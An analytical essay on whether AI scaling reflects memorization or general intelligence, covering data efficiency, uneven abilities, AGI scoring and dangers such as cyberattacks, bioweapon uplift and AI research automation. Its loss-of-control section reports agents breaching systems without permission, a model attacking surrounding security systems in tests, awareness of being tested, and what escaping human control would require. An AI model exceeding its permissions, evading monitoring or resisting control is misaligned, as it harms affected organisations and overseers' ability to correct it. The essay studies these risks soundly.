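They do, but only up to a point. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 20 tokens per parameter loses about as much from its limited size as from its limited data. An infinitely large model would lose nothing from its size, so it could afford to lose twice as much from its data and still match the original. Since the data term is proportional to $D^{-0.3658}$, that means using

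$$2^{1/0.3658} \approx 6.7$$

times less data. This stretches the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, but a factor of seven is small beside a gap of 10,000 or more.

Developers need to economize on text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. They asked how good a model one could train on 200 million tokens, roughly 150 million words, with unlimited computing power. The obvious methods are to repeat the text and to make the model bigger. Both helped at first, but eventually the model fitted the training text too closely and did worse on new text.

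Kim and colleagues fixed this by raising the penalty on large weights to as much as about 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than any single model's. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17 times.

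Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one new small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by eight small models. The new model kept 83% of the group's advantage. More surprisingly, a model trained with the help of text from a single model of the same size could outperform that model. Karpathy's warning that models deteriorate when they train on too much of their own output may still hold, but mixing in the original text avoided the problem here.

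The largest saving in data came from mathematics. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained Llama model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight versions trained with their methods averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2% from training once, with ordinary settings, on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. Some of it came from better training settings, and the model also benefited from its earlier pretraining.

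A fivefold saving in data is equivalent to 55 years of growth in web text at 3% a year, so it matters a lot to a developer who is running out of text. But closing the gap with children, a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, would take six or seven fivefold improvements multiplied together. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 used.

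### Learning from a prompt

All these figures are for training. A trained model can also learn from its prompt, often from very few examples. The Skeptic complains that a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model can't absorb the idea by training on one copy of Copernicus. But the model has a much better chance of using the idea if the book is in its prompt. The reversal curse showed the same contrast between training and prompting.

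The most famous example, which Patel raised with Chollet, is Kalamang, a rare language that Gemini 1.5 learned to translate using a grammar book. A book may contain 100,000 words, a thousandth of what a child hears while growing up. If the model really learned the language from one book, it seems odd to call it wasteful with data.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) found that nearly all the improvement in translation came from the book's example sentences printed with their translations, and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. The same was true for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

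This makes the achievement smaller, but it still isn't retrieval, because the model had to learn the Kalamang words and patterns from a modest number of sentences. That is an efficient use of data. But it apparently couldn't read a rule and apply it, as a linguistics student would. The models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that used new problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out an unfamiliar language from examples. However, each entry had to run on a single modest chip within 30 minutes, which rules out the largest models.

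Models need a lot of training data before they can learn this efficiently. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't learn reliably from prompts. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for doing so appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of language. Once models have this mechanism, they can learn very quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to work out new games, though such learning doesn't last.

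### What poor efficiency limits

The first step of the critics' argument is mostly right, since models need far more words than children and neither vision nor evolution explains this away. The second step holds for training but is doubtful for learning from a prompt. The third step, that such a system must be far from general intelligence, is true almost by definition if intelligence means efficiency at learning, as Chollet defines it. It doesn't follow if the question is what the finished system can do.

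One reason is that a single training run serves every copy of a model, which spreads the cost. Divided among a million copies, Llama's 11 trillion words come to 11 million each, fewer than a six-year-old has heard. Another reason is that where a computer can check the answers, a model can get all the practice it needs, even if that is 1,000 times as much as a person needs.

Running more copies of a model or adding more chips doesn't help where the data don't exist. If doctors have recorded only 40 cases of a disease, every copy of the model has the same 40 cases. A model might still learn a good deal from them, since the files would fit in a prompt. It would have more trouble with a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn and that nobody has written down, or with a market or a war in which last year's examples no longer apply. A person who learns more from each case keeps an advantage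 in those situations.

Critics would lose much of their case if a model trained on 100 million words, none of them written by a larger model, could form questions as five-year-olds do, match people on GLUE and learn new tasks from a prompt. If the largest models needed a hundredth as much data, they would still need more than children do, but they could learn many fields where text is scarce today. The optimists' case would weaken if the fivefold savings shrank as datasets grew from billions of tokens to trillions, or if a leading model, given a Kalamang grammar with every example sentence removed, translated no better than it did without the book, while human students improved.

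## Uneven abilities and what explains them

A learner that needs a lot of data should do well where data are plentiful and badly where they are scarce. Language models outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that look easier, which people in the field call a jagged profile. On the deflationary reading, the models' strengths are practised skills, and their failures show how little general ability they have. Optimists expect the weak areas to improve as loss falls.

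### From consultants to puzzle games

The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard's D3 Institute, reports that on an assignment to develop and launch a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

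The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had handled the figures correctly but missed something important in the interviews, and the consultants trusted it. Both assignments resembled their daily work, so they had no obvious way to tell which one GPT-4 would get wrong.

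GPT-4 is long out of date, but users still face the same difficulty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where its "holes" are.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, said in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Karpathy had later helped to popularize the term. She described models that got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She also described an experiment in which Gemini ran an online shop and reported that the "publish" button was broken. The button worked, but Gemini kept clicking in the wrong place.

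By mid-2026 the contrast was starker. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how a model that could work on Erdős problems and, according to OpenAI, had post-trained a smaller model by itself could score only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The score penalizes extra moves, so it isn't the share of games solved. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model verified to have solved any of the games. It usually worked out the rules but failed to turn them into a plan.

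This gap has mostly closed. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or nearly 100% with its memory features. The improvement does not show whether models' abilities have become more even overall, since people had chosen these games because models were bad at them.

### Data, rewards and design

One explanation is that models are good at whatever their training data cover well. If so, ability should follow the amount of text on a subject, and a weakness should disappear once developers collect more examples. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) offers a test, since people write far more about some features of language than about others. The three models it tested did best on vocabulary and verbs, and worst on sign languages, the structure of noun phrases and sound systems. A feature's visibility online seemed to explain part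 of the pattern, but not consistently across the models. In every area, including their best, the models did worse than someone who always gave the most common answer.

Toner puts more weight on checkable rewards, as Patel does when he explains the fast progress in mathematics and coding. Unlike data coverage, this explanation predicts that models will know a lot about business strategy without becoming much better strategists. Much has been written about the subject, but nobody can grade a strategy until years later. Toner's more everyday example is planning a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, which isn't intellectually demanding but gives a developer few checkable results to reward.

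The remaining explanation is that a language model's design differs from the brain's. People have lasting memory and bodies that see and move, so tasks that depend on these seem easy to us. On this view, models' abilities look jagged partly because we compare them with our own. Pocket calculators have been better than people at long division for decades, and we don't find that confusing. If this explanation is right, some weaknesses will persist however much data and practice a developer supplies, and different companies' models will share them.

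AI systems from different companies do share many weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that all the systems it tested had similarly shaped ability profiles, though at different levels. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of unseen objects were among the weakest. But the companies also train on largely the same internet data, so the coverage explanation predicts similar profiles too.

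Counting where lines cross in a picture would better distinguish between the explanations, because a program can draw millions of such pictures and check every answer. If models still failed after training on them, neither missing data nor missing rewards could be the reason. The lack of lasting memory is the best existing candidate for a design flaw, since more pretraining doesn't fix it.

Toner adds causes that have more to do with the work than with the model. To manage research grants, one of her colleagues has to deal with awkward websites and out-of-date guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception. Almost none of that fits into a prompt. Models also do worse when someone is trying to trick them, which is a serious problem for military use but a minor one for a model assisting a scientist.

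### Whether scores rise together

A model's abilities rise together, whereas one might expect them to improve independently if they were simply separate stores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Within a family of models, scores on these dimensions rose predictably with training compute.

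Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* followed in 2025 with newer benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, from science questions to software repair. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

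The next component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did better than expected at agentic tasks and worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

In a separate comparison of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The medians were 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those from the same category. (Epoch gives these two figures the other way round in another passage, but they are close either way.)

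Correlations like these can arise without any transfer between abilities. Among children aged 3 to 18, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both grow with age. If a model's release date explains 73% of the variance in each of two scores, and the rest is unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.73. This holds even if, among models released at the same time, those that do better on one test do no better on the other. Epoch itself warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

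Epoch therefore describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, where "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

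Other evidence points to separate abilities. *ReLE* (2026) compared Chinese models in 22 areas and concluded that how well a model did in one was a poor guide to how it did in another. Specialized agent systems beat commercial models at using tools, scoring 74.8 to 62.4, although the commercial models reasoned better. The specialized systems had trained on the exact format the test required.

*KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work without a hint. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. If Claude had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed, the two would have shared 47 of 61 tasks, or 77%. They shared 26 of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed, or 32%. Some of this low overlap is probably luck, and running each model twice would show how much. Many of the shared tasks had well-known solutions or verifiable answers, as both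 the coverage and the reward explanations predict.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of language models found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. The number depends on which tests are included, and a common factor can cover only abilities that have been tested. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) classified research papers by the abilities they examined, and found that 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language, while 3.5% studied how people use it in context.

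The common factor counts against the idea that models hold only isolated answers. It counts less strongly against Chollet's store of templates, because a larger store would have more templates for every subject. The remaining differences count against the view that one general ability explains everything, since models of similar overall strength still succeed at different things.

### Scoring ten abilities

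Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the profile directly. The 33 authors, who include Marcus, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores go together. Each ability is worth 10 points:

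| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide the weaknesses with "capability contortions", such as using a long prompt in place of lasting memory or a web search in place of reliable recall. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people rely on notebooks and libraries too, so whether a workaround matters depends on the job.

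The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed earns 9 points towards general intelligence even if it can't retain anything new. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average of the $n$ ability scores $s_i$ with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

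At $p=1$ the generalized mean is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, low scores pull it down more. For scores of 90 and 10, it is 50 at $p=1$, approaches 30 as $p$ nears zero, and is 18 at $p=-1$. Fourati averages the results from $p=-1$ to $p=1$, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the total) to 24%.

That 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the stricter averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with one part in a million. If he had used 1%, which is also close to zero, GPT-5 would score about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say the total can mislead and recommend reporting the profile alongside it.

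Another objection is that the ten abilities come from studies of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model would probably gain points for reasoning, but it would still score close to zero on memory storage unless the graders accepted saved notes.

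### Whether the profile is evening out

Whether GPT-5's abilities are more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities and GPT-5 on only one, which suggests a more even profile. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so GPT-5 is more uneven in absolute terms, but as a share of the average score the standard deviation fell by almost half.

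The deeper difficulty is that capability has no natural unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 60% on one test and from 90% to 95% on another. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 35, but it grows if measured by the odds of a right answer, which go from 9 times as high on the stronger test to nearly 13 times. Tests that models have almost mastered make comparison harder still, because they can't register further gains. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested six generations of Gemini on graded subtests and found that accuracy on semantic knowledge was at its ceiling even with the hardest questions included.

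*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a better scale, which would rank each AI system among people who took the same tests of ten faculties. The paper illustrates this only with hypothetical systems. The wording of questions also matters. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) finds that models with nearly equal scores can differ in how reliably they answer rephrased questions.

Developers can close particular gaps in AI's abilities quickly once they start working on them, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. There is much less evidence that its abilities are becoming more even overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that agents still fail roughly one attempt in three and that robots struggle in unstructured settings. Toner takes seriously the reply that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. She also stresses that AI wouldn't be harmless just because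 its abilities stayed uneven, and a dangerous ability could well be among its strongest.

A fair test would use several hundred tasks drawn at random from ordinary work and home life, rather than tasks that models are known to get wrong. Researchers would time people on the tasks and keep the tasks secret. For each new generation of models, they would measure how much success varies among tasks that take people equally long. If that variation shrank even on tasks with little written about them and no automatic way to check the result, Epoch's deep world would look much more likely. If it shrank only where developers had bought data or built practice environments, they would need to fix each weakness separately.

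## Which dangers require general intelligence

A model may not have to be general to be dangerous. Suppose Chollet is right that language models only retrieve and blend procedures that people have written down. People have written a great deal about breaking into computers, growing viruses and training neural networks, and Chollet agrees that memory can automate almost any task that stays the same. So Premise 3, that broad enough ability is dangerous, could hold for a system with no intelligence in his sense, as long as the harmful task requires little that is new.

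How dangerous a system is also depends on how many failures its task allows. A program that can break into 1% of companies will get into about ten if it tries 1,000, whereas a programmer who fixes 1% of bugs is useless. The attacker can see which attempts worked, so rare successes are enough, just as they are when a base model gets 256 tries at a mathematics problem. A brittle system is much less dangerous when each failure wastes months of work or alerts the victim.

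### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for an attacker to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second range.

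AISI had built an attack route into The Last Ones, and nobody was defending the network. Chollet could reasonably call what the model did there program fetching, in which it recognizes a known weakness, retrieves the known attack and moves on to the next weakness.

That description fits Zero Energy less well. This newer range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

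The models started without a login and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI found that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. This looks much more like building a new program than retrieving an old one. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

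A sceptic can reply that training may have covered hacking methods very densely, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and a developer can make any number of identical networks to attack. OpenAI tried to rule out the simplest version of this objection when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach that level in two ways. It can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have read about those in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that were made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript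 in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have memorized attacks on those two, though it may have memorized the general kind of attack.

An AI that breaks into a network does much the same harm whether it relies on general intelligence or on practice with many similar examples. If such practice is enough to break into a network that nobody is actively defending, then explaining scaling as memorization, compression and interpolation is no reason to expect that danger later.

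A lack of general intelligence may delay successful AI attacks on people who fight back. Zero Energy, the target in AISI's test, had automated protection but no human or AI security team. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could endanger real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the two companies may have set different standards for "hardened".

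Irregular also found that Astra scored 100% on attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against 51%. Evading detection means dealing with a security team that changes what it does, while a software flaw stays the same as an attacker studies it. One would therefore expect practised skill to reach its limit first in evasion, though a single pair of scores is weak evidence that it has.

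Many organizations have no such team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He told organizations not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened target. But according to Help Net Security, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

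### Helping people make biological weapons

Laboratory work in biology requires more than written instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off.

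Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. That seems reassuring, because those models did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's researchers.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the AI group would have been expected to finish, and a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues warn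 against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

The deflationary reading's predictions depend on why the models helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and rarely write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Wrong advice about a documented procedure is a gap in coverage, which developers can fill with more training even if models never learn to handle novelty.

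Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. AI already has larger effects on tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

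Newer evidence from developers is limited. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. They used either an early version of Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but acknowledged the small sample and one extreme result. These limitations leave it uncertain how much the models help, so the trial can't show that the help is negligible.

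Experts may gain more from AI than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents can increasingly run biological design software on their own, so an expert can try far more designs than before. Inventing a new weapon would still require going beyond recorded knowledge and waiting for slow experiments, so it is less likely to happen soon if models mainly memorize, compress and interpolate. That limitation would offer much less protection against known methods, because the main obstacles there are obtaining materials and doing the physical work, and neither depends on whether the model can reason about something new.

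### Automating AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, the other dangers might arrive sooner. The companies say this speedup has partly begun. Anthropic points to its eightfold increase in code, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention the time saved.

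To test whether AI can also make discoveries, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. They couldn't look up the findings, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had ideas similar to the authors' own but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6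 Sol, had similar results.

Chollet would expect this combination of fluent execution and poor judgement about what to do when a plan fails. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra, whose behaviour on Zero Energy suggests it may have better judgement.

An assistant with poor judgement can still speed up research. Suppose that engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% as long, so research goes slightly more than twice as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

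No public measure yet shows a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that anyone can trace to work done by AI. Epoch AI's capability index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. OpenAI's loss curve began falling more steeply less than a year ago, and Pachocki attributes only part of that change to AI.

A deflationary reading therefore implies a longer delay for full automation than for a doubling of the pace. The delay could be short if automated search can find the missing idea. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have already beaten human experts at several narrow research tasks with a clear numerical goal, such as improving the training of small models.

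### Losing control of AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can't stop them. In 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without permission, and OpenAI acknowledges that in one case they compromised another company's systems. The agents were probably using mostly practised skills. Training that rewards success can teach an agent to take any shortcut that works, and leading models are good at breaking into computers. Noticing that a shortcut lies outside the assigned task takes some flexibility, but far less than planning a lasting escape.

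OpenAI later tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is more capable and much better at unfamiliar games, so the tendency to break rules doesn't simply grow with the ability to adapt. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, so Astra may also have recognized the test.

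An AI system doesn't need general intelligence to carry out a single unauthorized break-in, but it would need much more of it to stay out of human control for months. It would have to obtain money and computers, hide from people looking for it, and make new plans whenever they discovered part of the old one. It couldn't find a procedure for this in its training data, because its opponents would keep changing their response. Models' lack of lasting memory would also be a serious handicap, though Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that good notes can make up for some of it. A deflationary reading of scaling is more reassuring about this danger than about any of the others.

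### Defences and friction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They expect the best protection against misuse to come from outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't know whether the sender wants to advertise a product or commit fraud, so email filters and other defences have to catch the fraud. They also think that tools for finding software flaws can favour defenders, who can fix the flaws before attackers find them. (Both men also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so its findings match what two of its authors already expected.)

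Some evidence supports the point about defenders. When AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own systems, each one found something worth fixing.

Mistakes also hurt an attacker more on a real network than in a test such as The Last Ones, which had no penalty for setting off an alert. If an attacker has a 98% chance of going unnoticed at each of 32 steps, it completes all of them undetected about half the time. At 90% per step, it does so only 3% of the time. Brittle systems should therefore do badly in long attacks on networks that people are monitoring.

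This is more reassuring about one decisive campaign than about many cheap ones. An attacker that succeeds only 3% of the time would still average three successes in a hundred attempts, which would cost $16,800 at Zero Energy's median of $168 each. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

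Slow adoption can also hurt defenders, because an organization that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to improve its security. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh urged organizations to fix flaws within hours and disconnect systems they can't maintain, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Safeguards on commercial models give defenders some time, but anyone can run an open-weight model without them. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months.

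### Why overall scores give little warning

If memorization, compression and interpolation do explain away AI scaling, the dangers that would come later are mainly those that require AI to make discoveries that are slow to check or to outmanoeuvre people for a long time. These include fully automated research, new biological weapons and a lasting loss of control. Attacks on poorly defended networks and better advice on known biological methods would come almost as soon.

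It also makes a model's overall level of ability a poor warning sign, because one ability can jump while a broad index stays flat. GPT-6 Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index at release, so anyone relying on that index would have missed the model's jump on Zero Energy.

Testing for each danger separately is better, but it may still give little warning. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which AISI said "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Jakarta Post.

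## What each view implies for how soon

If tests give little warning of a dangerous ability, people have to rely more on forecasts. If the deflationary reading of scaling is right, the present method is less likely to ever reach general ability, but that doesn't give a date, because nobody knows when someone will find a better method. On the optimists' reading, the present method works, but it's uncertain how much further loss has to fall. Knowing that would give a date, but OpenAI admits it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities earlier falls would bring. For people in the middle, the date depends mostly on when someone works out continual learning.

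The deflationary reading also predicts that the abilities developers can easily train for will come first. Epoch AI found some support for this when it checked whether four measures of AI progress had accelerated. Three sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. It is only one test, but a general rise in understanding should have shown up there too.

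### The 2023 debate, three years later

Much of what Patel's Skeptic and Believer said in December 2023 can now be checked. In *Will scaling work?*, the Skeptic said that models already matched the average person on tests of memory and interpolation, but weren't "even in the running" on SWE-bench and ARC, which he thought measured real problem-solving. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the version of ARC he meant. Agents now pass enough of SWE-bench's tests that people argue about the quality of the work instead. METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass. The Skeptic also said that models couldn't correct their own reasoning, but coding agents now do this all the time, at least when they can run their code.

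He was furthest out on the amount of scale needed. By his extrapolation, an AI that could write a sound scientific paper would take about a billion times the computing power of the biggest models of 2023. At the Believer's prices, that would cost hundreds of times world GDP. Nobody has spent anything like it, yet AI has produced new mathematics that experts find exciting. (Outside mathematics the forecast has held up better, since the researchers who graded two AI-written machine learning papers rejected both.)

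The Believer predicted the timing better than the Skeptic, though not for the reason he gave first. He expected the scaling trend to continue, but OpenAI's base models hardly improved at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in those years came from his fallback, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's rare successes until they become common. The Skeptic had found a real weakness in pretraining, but developers got around it much sooner than he expected. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out ones the model already has, but the answer mattered less to the timing than the Skeptic thought.

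The Believer also said that researchers at the big laboratories were confident about this fallback but couldn't give details. The Skeptic dismissed their confidence as "vibes" from people with a financial interest, but the researchers turned out to be right. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) relays a similar conversation that Patel described in October 2026. Someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, and wouldn't explain why. This forecast deserves some weight but not much, because one earlier success is little evidence.

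In 2023, Patel gave 70% odds to AGI by 2040 through scaling and 30% to the Skeptic. These odds combine a question about the method with one about the date, so they don't cover a language model that becomes AGI in 2045 or a different method that gets there in 2035. It is also too early to score them.

### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Company leaders have often been too optimistic. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls the prediction "still clearly wrong".

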